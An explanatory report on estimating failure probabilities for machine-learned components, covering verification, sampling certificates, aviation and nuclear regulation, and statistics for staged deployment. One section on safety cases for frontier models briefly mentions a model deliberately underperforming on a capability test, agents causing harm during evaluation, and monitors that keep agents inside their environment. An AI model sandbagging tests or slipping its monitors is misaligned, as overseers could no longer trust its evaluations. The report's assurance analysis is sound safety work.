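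The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Qualifying such a program for avionics from records of how people built it would be hard. It would help to require verifiers to output each proof in full, which Ladner and colleagues mention as a long-term goal. A small separate program could then check the proof, and the assessor would need to trust only that program. This resembles putting a simple guard around a complex component.

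### Certificates from random samples

Sampling methods need only a network's outputs, so they can handle networks that are too large for a verifier. In randomised smoothing, the detector adds random noise to many copies of an image and reports the majority answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that if at least a fraction p of the noisy copies would get the same answer, with p above one half, no change to the image smaller than the following radius can alter the majority:

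radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, the radius is 0.58. An attacker could alter one pixel value by half its range without changing the answer. But if the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical colour image for VGG-16, each value can change by less than half a brightness level within the radius.

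The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, so the vehicle has to process many noisy copies of each image. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, it would need about 690 copies that all give the same answer. The majority answer can also be wrong, in which case smoothing would certify that the detector keeps missing the pallet.

#### What "Bounding the Black Box" certifies

Levy and Perl propose a certificate in which δ is the highest acceptable failure probability and ε is the range of input changes covered. For a correctly classified image, their tool makes random changes within ε and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If these scores fit a bell curve, perhaps after a transformation, the tool uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would pass a chosen confidence threshold. It repeats this for a random set of images, averages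 the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The bound the tool compares with δ doesn't account for obstacles the detector misses to begin with, attackers, inputs outside the certified range, or later changes in the environment. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random samples can miss a narrow region of failures. They also acknowledge that the formal guarantee is lost when the scores don't fit a bell curve, which often happens when language models receive text with typing errors.

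The reported estimates agree well with exact results where those are available. On ACAS Xu networks, they were within 1% of the exact probabilities. In a test with typing errors, the tool estimated that 94.44% of altered inputs would still get the right answer, and the exact figure was 94.61%. That difference of 0.17 percentage points is acceptable when the failure probability is about 5%, but it is 17 times the example vehicle's entire allowance of 0.01%.

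Their case study, an emergency braking camera, adopts a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour and explains the procedure, but reports no measured bound. The margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

images for a margin t at confidence 1 − α. Even if every image had a perfect score, a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would take 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A margin of one in 10,000 would take 230 million, compared with 46,000 demands for a direct test without failures. Levy and Perl accept that the inequality is very conservative. A tighter one would reduce these numbers, though it would not add the missing kinds of failure.

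### From local results to a failure rate

The braking case study divides the camera's problems into glare, scratches and sensor noise, and weights each by how often it occurs. The same method can turn local results of any kind into a failure rate. Engineers divide the possible inputs into cells. If Q(c) is the probability that a demand falls in cell c, and B(c) is an upper bound on the probability of failure there, then

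probability of failure on demand ≤ the sum of Q(c) × B(c) over all cells.

Pai uses the same kind of sum over individual inputs. A cell with a sound proof has a bound of zero, and a cell with no evidence has to count as failing every time. Suppose sampling and proofs give the following results.

| Part of the input space | Share of use | Failure bound | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 90% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
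| Weaker evidence | 9.9% | 10⁻³ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Unverified | 0.1% | 1 | 100 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 100% | | about 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

About 90% of the total comes from the unverified 0.1%. Even perfect results everywhere else would leave a bound of one in 1,000, ten times the vehicle's limit.

To meet the limit, the developers might first halve the bound for the middle row. The unverified part could then be no more than about one obstacle in 24,000. Showing that at 99% confidence would take about 110,000 recorded obstacles with none in an unverified cell, compared with 46,000 demands in a direct test. But the recordings would be cheaper, because nobody has to run the vehicle or judge its response. The vehicle could also stop whenever it recognises an unverified input. That would replace possible collisions with an unnecessary stop on about one demand in 1,000.

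#### Dong and colleagues' model

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use this approach for classifiers. They estimate the operational profile from a dataset, then estimate the classifier's error rate on small variations of each data point. A statistical model combines the two estimates to give the probability of misclassifying a random input, with a confidence bound. Engineers can enter that probability in a fault tree for the whole system. The case studies include a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle.

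They count an answer only if it is both stable and correct, since a classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly stable. They rely on an earlier finding to know the correct answer throughout a small region around an image. In several image collections, images with different labels were far enough apart that a region of the usual size should contain only one correct label. This may not be true of other collections.

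Dong and colleagues prefer estimating the proportion of failures to proving a worst case, because hardly any classifier withstands every possible change to every input, and all practical applications accept some risk. This is reasonable for ordinary use, but their method has trouble covering the inputs because it divides the input space into cells, and the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of input values. One of their examples has only two values, the coordinates of a point in a square, so 100 divisions along each side give 10,000 cells. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 values, and dividing the range of each in half would give a number of cells with more than 2,400 digits.

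For images, then, assessors can examine only small regions around a sample of photographs. The vehicle's next photograph will almost certainly fall outside all of them, because even a slight movement changes some pixels by more than a few brightness levels. If only the examined regions count as verified, nearly all use would be unverified. An assessor can avoid this by assuming that the unexamined regions resemble the sampled ones, but ordinary random testing depends on much the same assumption. The number of images needed for a valid random test doesn't depend on how many are possible, so Dong and colleagues seem wrong to say that conventional test-based methods need large samples because there are so many possible images.

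The method is much stronger for networks with few inputs, because cells can then fill the whole space. In one group of competition problems, control tasks with two to six inputs had to meet safety conditions over the entire range of states. The winner settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. If such a proof is sound, the probability of breaking the stated conditions is zero under any operational profile within that range. The case for calling a small learned controller fault-free could therefore be stronger than it is for many conventional programs.

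### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them from the operational profile. Someone who wants the vehicle to hit a pallet can search for an appearance that the detector misses and use it every time, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ in normal use may rise to nearly 1. In the worked case, the attacker would choose something from the unverified 0.1%. An attacker with access to the network can search efficiently by calculating which pixel changes most reduce the score for the right answer.

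A worst-case proof holds for any change an attacker chooses, but only within the region it covers. A proof for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel gives no protection against a sticker, which changes a few pixels by much more than that. The smoothing radius of 0.58 covers a large change to one pixel value, but changing 100 values by half their range gives a Euclidean distance of 5, which is far outside that radius.

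The operator of a private site might reasonably keep attackers out with a fence and rely on a bound for normal use, but the provider of a public chatbot can't do the same. One group of competition problems used small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Each region was a box around numerical representations of many rewordings of one sentence. The two best tools found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, though some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs for the other 418 boxes cover only the rewordings that fall inside them, and not the language model that converts sentences into numbers.

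### Conditions that nobody can write down

The ACAS Xu rules are easy to state because the network's inputs are physical quantities. A pedestrian detector's inputs are pixels, and nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images containing a pedestrian. Most image proofs avoid this problem by starting from a labelled photograph and requiring the network to give the same label to every image that differs only slightly from it. These proofs therefore depend on that label being correct, and they give no information about pedestrians who look different from those in the photographs.

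Another approach replaces the formula with a second network. In one group of competition problems, a network generates road images from five numbers: the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that control the surroundings. The verifier then checks whether a learned distance estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The best tools settled 20 of 21 problems, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12. Engineers can understand a region stated as a range of distances far better than one stated in pixels. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to wet vehicles if the generator never learned to draw them.

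Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" extend this idea to whole systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification within that model. When the guarantee is a probability, it has the form of a failure bound.

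Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative, which fits their view that nobody can yet understand a learned component well enough to rule out faults.

A supporter could reply that a proof does not require anyone to understand the network's internal workings. The competition's winner, for example, proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters that nobody had explained. But a proof that the example vehicle is reliable would still need a model of the world, which would have to describe how every kind of obstacle looks to the camera and how often each one appears. An assessor with a 2% doubt about whether that model is accurate enough could not reach 99% confidence in the vehicle from the proof alone, just as simulated tests could not overcome the same doubt about a simulator.

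## What regulators and developers now ask for before approval

A company that has tested its obstacle detector, added a guard and proved what it can about the network still needs approval, and what it must show depends on the industry. Aviation regulators publish long lists of evidence, while nuclear inspectors rely more on judgement. In most countries, a company can release a general-purpose language model without any regulator's approval.

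### The steps in EASA's guidance

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in Issue 2 of a concept paper on machine learning. Suppose the company wants to use its detector in a system that brakes an aircraft when something blocks the taxiway.

The applicant must first state how much authority the system has. At Level 1, the system only assists a pilot, who makes every decision and carries it out. At Level 2, the system may act by itself, for example by braking automatically, but the pilot supervises and can always override it. At Level 3, which Issue 2 doesn't cover, the system acts with little or no supervision.

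The company also has to give the system an assurance level from A to E. EASA will initially accept learned components only at Level C or below, so it won't accept the detector if a failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA says it has little operating experience with its own guidance, and that nobody yet knows how to meet some of the objectives for the highest levels. The limit is Level D for unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels. A developer may not give items inside a learned component a reduced level, although separate learned components in one system may have different levels.

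The remaining work follows a W-shaped diagram. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) traces the diagram to an earlier project by the regulator and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. The W adds a second V to the conventional V-model because engineers check the network once after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

The company defines the detector's operating domain by listing the conditions under which it will work, such as light, rain and taxiing speed, and the permitted range of each. It also has to include conditions that matter only to the network, such as how much vibration blurs the camera image. The detector's ranges can be narrower than the aircraft's. If the aircraft taxis in snow but the detector is meant only for dry taxiways, there has to be some other means of detecting the snow and keeping the aircraft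 safe without the detector. EASA accepts that this is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings.

**Data requirements.** Written requirements for the images and labels come next, covering their origin, accuracy, completeness and match to the operating domain. The company divides the data into separate sets for training, choosing between models and final testing. In safety-related applications, the test set may not share any data points with the other two, and ideally it consists of real images, with synthetic ones where needed. The ban on shared data points would still allow two frames of the same truck, taken a tenth of a second apart, to go into different sets, so a careful assessor would ask for different trucks in each set.

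Before training starts, the company records the network's architecture, the loss function and the performance it expects. The company, not EASA, also chooses the acceptable levels for measures such as stability. After training, the company documents how the process went and shows that repeating it gives similar results.

To verify the trained model, the company measures its performance on the test set and checks that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't change the network's answers much. It also tests the model in fog and snow, on images from outside the operating domain, and on inputs designed to fool the network. EASA calls formal proof promising for this step but notes that current methods seem limited to local evaluations. If the test results lead the company to change the data or the training, it may need a new test set.

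EASA also asks for coverage of every pair of operating conditions. If the company divides each of ten conditions into five ranges, it has 1,125 pairs of ranges to cover, compared with almost ten million combinations of all ten conditions. Covering every pair would expose a detector that fails on wet taxiways at dusk, but might miss one that fails only when the sun is also directly ahead.

**Implementation and integration.** Engineers then convert the network for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it. Ordinary avionics standards cover the code that runs the network. Graphics processors, which many networks run on, will need new guidance because their timing can be hard to predict. The company repeats the performance test on the converted network, then tests the component with the real sensors and the systems around it. Finally, it checks that the verification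 was complete.

Most of this is the process evidence that learning assurance was meant to supply, and it has the same limits as any data requirements when used to support a failure bound. But EASA goes beyond process in one respect.

### From test results to a failure probability

Ordinary avionics software can be approved without a failure rate. For learned components, EASA requires performance measurements to provide a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur if the safety assessment is quantitative.

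EASA sketches how to do this. Applied to the example detector, with figures from earlier in its history, the calculation might go as follows:

1. The engineers define the failure as never reporting an obstacle during a whole approach to it, because a miss in one frame may not matter.
2. They measure it. The detector misses 100 of 10,000 obstacles, or 1%.
3. They add a margin for the difference between the test and operation. At 99% confidence, this raises the figure to about 1.3%.
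4. They take account of the other components. If the system may fail on one demand in 10,000 and has a simple guard, the doubt about whether the guard is fault-free can be no more than about 0.8%.
5. They look for conditions in which the errors gather. If 55 of the misses were among the 1,000 obstacles seen at dusk, the company could ban operation at dusk. The remaining 45 misses in 9,000 support a bound of about 0.7%, ideally confirmed on fresh obstacles, and the permitted doubt about the guard rises to about 1.4%.

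This is a sensible way to get a reliability figure, and it uses testing in a statistically justified way. For redundant designs that rely on independent items, EASA also usefully asks for a check that the items' errors are uncorrelated.

EASA is cautious about the result. It notes that such error rates are averages, and that relating machine learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. A detector with an average error rate of 1% could still miss half of all obstacles on a particular taxiway.

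EASA's restriction at Level C also keeps learned components roughly where direct testing is still feasible. Aviation rules demand numerical analysis mainly for hazardous and catastrophic failures, and EASA doesn't yet accept learned components where those failures could result. For the major failures that belong to Level C, the usual limit is about one in 100,000 flight hours. If an aircraft met a blocked taxiway once in 100 hours (an assumed figure), that limit would equal one failure in 1,000 demands, and about 4,600 failure-free demands would demonstrate it at 99% confidence. EASA doesn't give the feasibility of testing as its reason for the restriction, but it is a good reason.

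### Generalisation bounds

EASA's guidance also requires a generalisation bound, a limit on the gap between a model's error rate on its development data and its error rate in operation. The bound holds with a stated probability over the datasets the developers could have drawn. If the detector misses 1% of obstacles in training images and the gap is less than 0.5 percentage points, it misses less than 1.5% in operation.

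The classical bound depends on how flexible the model is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the model family could produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. A very flexible family can simply memorise its training images, so good results on those images say little about new ones. In the version that EASA quotes,

gap < √( [d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N ),

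where d is the VC dimension, N is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails to hold.

Suppose the detector's model family has a VC dimension of one million, which is plausible or even low for a network with millions of weights, and the company trains it on ten million independent images. At 99% confidence, the gap between the error rates in training and in operation is then less than 0.55. If the detector has a 1% error rate in training, the bound cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 56% in operation. Reducing the bound on the gap to one percentage point would take about 120 billion images, and reducing it to one in 10,000 would take around two quadrillion.

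EASA reports the same difficulty from its joint work with Daedalean. For large models such as neural networks, the bounds were often too large to be useful unless the developers had an unreasonable amount of training data. The bounds are valid, but they are large because they must hold for every model in the family, including one that has memorised the training images. The network may well do much better than its bound guarantees.

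The gap is smaller for smaller families, falling to about three percentage points with a VC dimension of 1,000 and the same ten million images, but that is still far too large for a strict target. EASA hopes that compressing models or finding sharper mathematics will help. It also ran a two-year research project, MLEAP, whose tasks included finding methods to judge whether a dataset represents its domain. EASA expected the results to refine this objective.

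In the meantime, EASA lets applicants use a bound that doesn't depend on the model's complexity. The applicant sets aside a large test set and calculates the gap from that. With 10,000 test obstacles, a standard inequality gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence, and a direct calculation from the 100 misses gives 0.3 percentage points. But this is the ordinary statistical test. It has to meet the same conditions, and it needs just as many demands to show a given failure rate. The requirement for a generalisation bound therefore adds little to a well-designed test, at least for large networks.

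### How far the European rules have got

The concept paper is guidance that EASA describes as neither definitive nor detailed, but it can become binding on a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a requirement added when existing rules do not fit a new design. EASA issued it after receiving proposals to put neural networks into aircraft systems. It required applicants under the small-aeroplane rules to show compliance with each applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. The gaps EASA identified in those rules concerned explainability and ethics, and it did not mention the lack of a failure rate.

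In November 2025 EASA proposed general rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. EASA planned to begin with specifications because they are easier to change than binding law. It expects the new material to maintain the current level of safety, but this is hard to test without an estimate of how often learned components fail. EASA also wants to leave room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

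The proposal is generic, and a second one, planned for 2026, is supposed to apply it to the rules for each part of aviation. The second proposal had probably not appeared by September 2026. EASA (2026) listed its recent work in a paper for a conference that month, and included the first proposal and a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper, but no second proposal. The draft of Issue 3 came out in June and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems that operate with a remote human or none (EASA, 2026). It would cover a taxiing system that brakes without a pilot. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

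Industry is writing a standard to go with these rules. The European body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and its American partner, SAE International, calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and a study of what reinforcement learning would require are due in mid-2027.

The first version of the standard covers only supervised learning with models that don't change after training, according to a presentation based on the seventh draft (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management. For aircraft, it goes up to Level C, the same limit as EASA's. For air traffic systems, the draft goes one grade higher than EASA said it would initially accept, so EASA might not accept a system that follows the standard. The standard leaves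 security and human factors to other documents.

Both the guidance and the draft standard exclude the hardest cases, which are networks that learn in service and functions with the strictest targets. This is reasonable for a first step, but approvals under these rules will not show whether learning assurance can support a bound of one failure in a billion hours.

### The American approach

Europe is writing general guidance before it approves applications, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from the applications companies bring to it. The FAA began working on machine learning in earnest around 2022. It handles new questions through issue papers, in which the regulator and the applicant record a problem that existing rules do not settle and work out how the applicant will resolve it.

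The FAA's case-by-case approach suits a company with an unusual design, since the company doesn't have to wait for a standard, and the FAA may learn from the first approvals what evidence is useful. But other companies learn less about what they will have to show. A supplier of obstacle detectors can read EASA's objectives today and start collecting images to match them. With the FAA, it has to open a discussion about its own product, and two applicants could end up with different requirements.

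American researchers have also looked for more general criteria that don't assume a particular way of developing software. The best known are the Overarching Properties, which FAA and NASA staff helped to develop. An applicant must argue that a product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the behaviour the developers defined is the behaviour people actually need.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the developers defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
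- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

FAA-funded researchers applied these properties to a learned runway-alignment system in 2026. The idea is appealing because none of the three properties is stated in terms of lines of code or traceability. The intent property also addresses the kind of mistake behind the Warsaw accident, where the software met requirements that were wrong.

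The obstacle detector misses 1% of obstacles, so it lacks correctness if the company defines the intended behaviour as detecting every obstacle. If the company instead defines the intended behaviour as missing no more than 1.5%, a valid test would support correctness. But correctness then becomes a statistical claim, with all the conditions of a statistical test, and the company must show under intent that the rest of the aircraft can cope with the misses.

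Innocuity is even harder to show, because a reviewer can't identify the weights that serve no requirement and therefore can't argue that they are harmless. The properties are a better description of what approval should establish than a list of coding activities, but they don't provide the missing evidence.

Military regulators face the same gap. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) warns that AI may bring safety risks that are hard to quantify in a whole system's safety case, especially because low-level requirements and their verification differ from those of ordinary software. It says it cannot yet prescribe a way to resolve this that doesn't rely on protection from the surrounding design. This position is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability perspective.

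### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have written much less about what evidence they would accept for a learned component. A 2024 joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators offers principles to consider rather than a list of objectives. It advises that the simplest possible technology should work alongside AI in many applications. This leaves room for AI in a nuclear plant but suggests that something simpler should normally perform the safety function.

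Existing British rules have a similar effect. Suppose an operator adds a learned system that watches for signs of a cooling failure to a plant whose conventional shutdown system has a justified claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. Without a robust justification, the operator could claim no better than about three failures in ten demands for the learned system. Even if the two systems failed independently, adding it would improve the combined failure rate by a factor of only about three. Most operators would probably find it simpler to claim no reliability for the learned system and treat any help it gives as a bonus.

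To claim more, the operator would need the usual combination of good production and independent checking. A learned component's error rate can be measured on a fair sample if the rate is moderate. It is harder to show how that error rate translates into failures of the plant's safety functions, because demands on those functions are rare, accidents differ from one another, and nobody can collect thousands of real examples to test on.

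Operators have no purpose-made standard to follow. The international standards that ONR's *Characterisation of AI* reviews cover functional safety in general, the management of AI within organisations, and road vehicles. The functional safety document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Developers can assess the first class with existing safety standards. For the second, they can identify other methods that meet the same goals, and for the third, nobody knows of suitable methods. The classes help in deciding how to proceed, but they are again grades and provide no failure rate.

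As a result, AI can more easily be approved for giving advice in a nuclear plant than for use in a protection system. An error in a learned program that schedules inspections might leave a cracked pipe in service for longer, but other safeguards could still prevent an accident. An error in a shutdown system removes one of those safeguards. The scheduling program still needs some scrutiny, because engineers who come to rely on it may stop looking for cracks themselves.

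### Safety cases for general-purpose models

EASA's treatment of bought-in models shows how badly general-purpose models fit these regimes. An applicant who uses only some of a bought-in model's functions has to analyse and deactivate the rest. A company could do this for a vision model with separate outputs for trucks and runway markings. But if it used a large language model to summarise radio messages, it could not turn off the model's ability to write poetry or invent a clearance. It could only restrict which inputs reach the model and what happens to its outputs.

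Developers of general-purpose models have borrowed a different idea from safety engineering, the safety case. It sets out a claim about a system, the conditions under which the claim holds, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. For a language model, the main claim might be that releasing it will not seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones until each rests on something they can test or inspect.

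The easiest argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Its developer gives it dangerous tasks, tries hard to make it succeed, and reports that it fails. This is a statistical test, so if a model fails all 200 attempts at a simulated cyberattack, the developer can say with 99% confidence that it succeeds less than about 2.3% of the time on attempts of that kind. With 10,000 similar attempts a day by users, that would still allow up to about 230 successes a day. The bound also applies to real attackers only if the developer's attempts are as skilful as theirs, and real attackers may find better prompts.

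Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are adequate. Filters may block harmful requests, or a monitor may stop an agent from leaving its permitted environment. Since the filter is usually another learned model, the developer has to measure how often the model and filter fail together when people are deliberately looking for such failures.

Alternatively, the developer can argue that the model would not try to cause harm even if it could. This requires evidence about how the model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave, and perhaps about its internal workings. Of these arguments, it is the most similar to claiming that simple software has no faults, a belief that process evidence supports. It is also the hardest to justify, since Bloomfield and Rushby expect such models to contain a huge number of rare defects.

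#### A case before training begins

In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should precede frontier training runs, the large runs that produce the most capable models. A model can do harm while it is still in training, and the July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can do harm during evaluation. But there is no finished model to test when training begins, so the developer has to argue from the security of the training environment, the behaviour of earlier models and forecasts of the new model's capabilities.

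Such a case could support a bound on the probability of some narrow events. For example, a developer might test a network barrier thoroughly and claim that no agent in training can contact an outside computer through it. Process evidence and failure-free tests are both useful for that claim because the barrier is a conventional component. The case could also commit the developer to stop if the model passes a certain test earlier than expected. But the case couldn't contain a measured failure rate for the model, and any forecast of one would be rough. When Jones and colleagues predicted rare outputs for models that already existed, their predictions were often off by a factor of 20 or more.

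#### What can go wrong with a safety case

Older industries have learned that a safety case can look thorough and still be wrong. In 2006, not long after its safety case was finished, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. In his official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, which led people to look for evidence that supported this conclusion.

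A company that has released several models without a disaster could easily make the same mistake. It also has a commercial reason to reach the favourable conclusion, and it often both writes the case and judges whether it is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that anyone writing an assurance case search for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. For the cyberattack claim, one defeater is that the model may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly. The developer would need to answer that before the 200 failures could count as evidence.

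An outside assessor with access to the model would help, as independent checking does for a nuclear protection system, because the assessor could run new tests as well as read the developer's. Even then, the safety case would be no stronger than its weakest necessary claim, and it may be weaker because doubts can add up. If the case depends on ten separate claims and the assessor is 99% confident in each, the total doubt may be as high as 10%.

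#### Thresholds instead of failure rates

The safety frameworks that developers publish mostly rely on capability thresholds. For example, if tests suggest that a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer promises to add stronger safeguards before release. Like an assurance level, a threshold ties the amount of protection to the severity of the possible harm, but it doesn't limit how often the protection may fail.

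The conclusions are usually in words rather than numbers. In its 2025 pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic judged the risk that misaligned actions by its deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. Readers cannot tell from this whether the company would have accepted one chance in 1,000 or one in a million. But a precise figure might have been worse, because nobody has the data to support one and readers might have mistaken it for a measurement.

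No major developer appears to have published a safety case that states a justified failure probability for a general-purpose model across all its uses. This is unsurprising, since it is hard even to count the demands made on an assistant or to recognise its failures. Developers could state a failure probability for narrower claims, such as how often a filter lets through requests from a fixed test collection, provided they also said how little this indicates about the filter's performance against a determined attacker.

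The table compares what each regime asks for. The regimes also differ on how an update to an approved system affects the claim.

| Regime | Evidence required | Permitted criticality | Treatment of updates | Numerical claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 2 | Operating domain, data, training, model tests, generalisation bound, integration | Level C at most; Level D for unsupervised learning | No learning in service; changes to data or training may require a new test set | Failure probabilities where the safety assessment needs them |
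| ED-324/ARP6983, draft | Development process centred on learning assurance | Level C at most in aircraft | Only models that stay fixed after training | An assurance level |
| FAA | Worked out with each applicant | Worked out with each applicant | Worked out with each applicant | No general figure for learned software |
| British nuclear regulation | Good production and independent checks, with simpler technology alongside AI in many applications | No fixed grade for AI; claims depend on justification | Existing training data presumed inadequate for a new operation | One failure in 10,000 demands at best for any computer-based system |
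| General-purpose model developers | Capability tests, safeguards and a written argument | Set by the developer | Varies with the developer's framework | Usually none for the model as a whole |

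## Keeping the bound valid in service

Even a costly assessment before operation can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. Once a vehicle is in service, however, every obstacle it meets is a further test, drawn from the real operational profile rather than an estimate of it.

### What a clean record predicts

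With no other information, n hours without a failure give only an even chance of n more, while a 95% belief in fault-freeness gives about a 96% chance of 10n more. The 96% is a worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that the worst case puts the other 5% on a single failure rate. Let u be the chance that a vehicle with that rate gets through the first n hours. Its chance of getting through 11n hours is u¹¹, so

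chance of 10n more hours without a failure = (0.95 + 0.05 × u¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05 × u).

If u is near 0, a faulty vehicle would have failed already, and if u is near 1, it will probably survive the next 10n hours too. The chance of no failure in those hours is lowest in between, at 0.964 when u is about 0.78. At that value, a faulty vehicle fails about once in 4n hours, so the clean record reduces the assessor's doubt only from 5% to about 4%. A faulty vehicle then has a 91% chance of failing in the next 10n hours, which makes the overall chance of a failure about 3.6%.

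*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how strong the initial belief must be for other predictions.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Belief needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

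A failure-free record helps most with predictions about short periods. To be 95% sure that the system will run without failure for as long again, the assessor can start from a belief of 82%, but for 100 times as long, that starting belief has to be about 95%.

### Deploying in stages

A developer can use short predictions to introduce a system gradually. The developer starts with a few vehicles, claims only that they will probably have no accident in the coming year, and uses that year's record to support a larger claim for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system that needs assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year. Under the tenfold rule, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough for the first year. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests a similar approach for neural networks, in which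 the operator relaxes restrictions on use as confidence grows.

A prediction that covers a fixed amount of operation runs out sooner when the fleet grows. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run on a restricted site for two years (120 vehicle-months) without an accident. With an initial belief of 92%, this supports 95% confidence in another 600 vehicle-months without an accident. Five vehicles would take ten years to cover that, but if the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will cover it in about ten months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the period the prediction covers never falls below 15.4 months.

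The safety engineer Philip Koopman criticises staged deployment when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when it starts from a justified prior belief, but he points out that early users take more risk. If a developer accepts a 5% chance of an accident every year while its fleet grows from 10 vehicles to 1,000, each vehicle's share of that risk falls from 0.5% to 0.005%.

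Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethically sound, because the risk is tolerable from the first day and experience then lowers the estimate further. Their argument depends heavily on the initial belief. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of an accident of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is a bad one. A bad model would have only about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 flights safely, so a clean record would soon remove most of the risk, but passengers would be exposed to that risk while the record accumulated.

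The initial belief is also harder to justify for public roads. Bishop and colleagues think fault-freeness is plausible for the simple safety systems of vehicles in mines and factories, but not for cars in ordinary traffic. For such cars, they suggest a belief in a very low accident rate, which works like fault-freeness for a short time. If a developer is 80% confident that its test cars have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, the table's method allows three months of operation for every month completed, at 90% confidence. This holds for roughly the first million kilometres, over which a car at that limit would have a 1% chance of an accident.

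### Miles, injuries and deaths

Deaths are so rare that driverless cars need an enormous record to show anything about them. In 2013, American road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free tests, the distance a driverless car must cover without a death to show a lower rate at 95% confidence is

n = ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles.

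This figure comes from a 2016 RAND Corporation study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how prior confidence in a car's safety affects the amount of road testing needed. If an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough. With only 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, more than RAND's figure. The stronger belief would probably have to rest on safety systems that don't use machine learning, because engineers can verify those conventionally.

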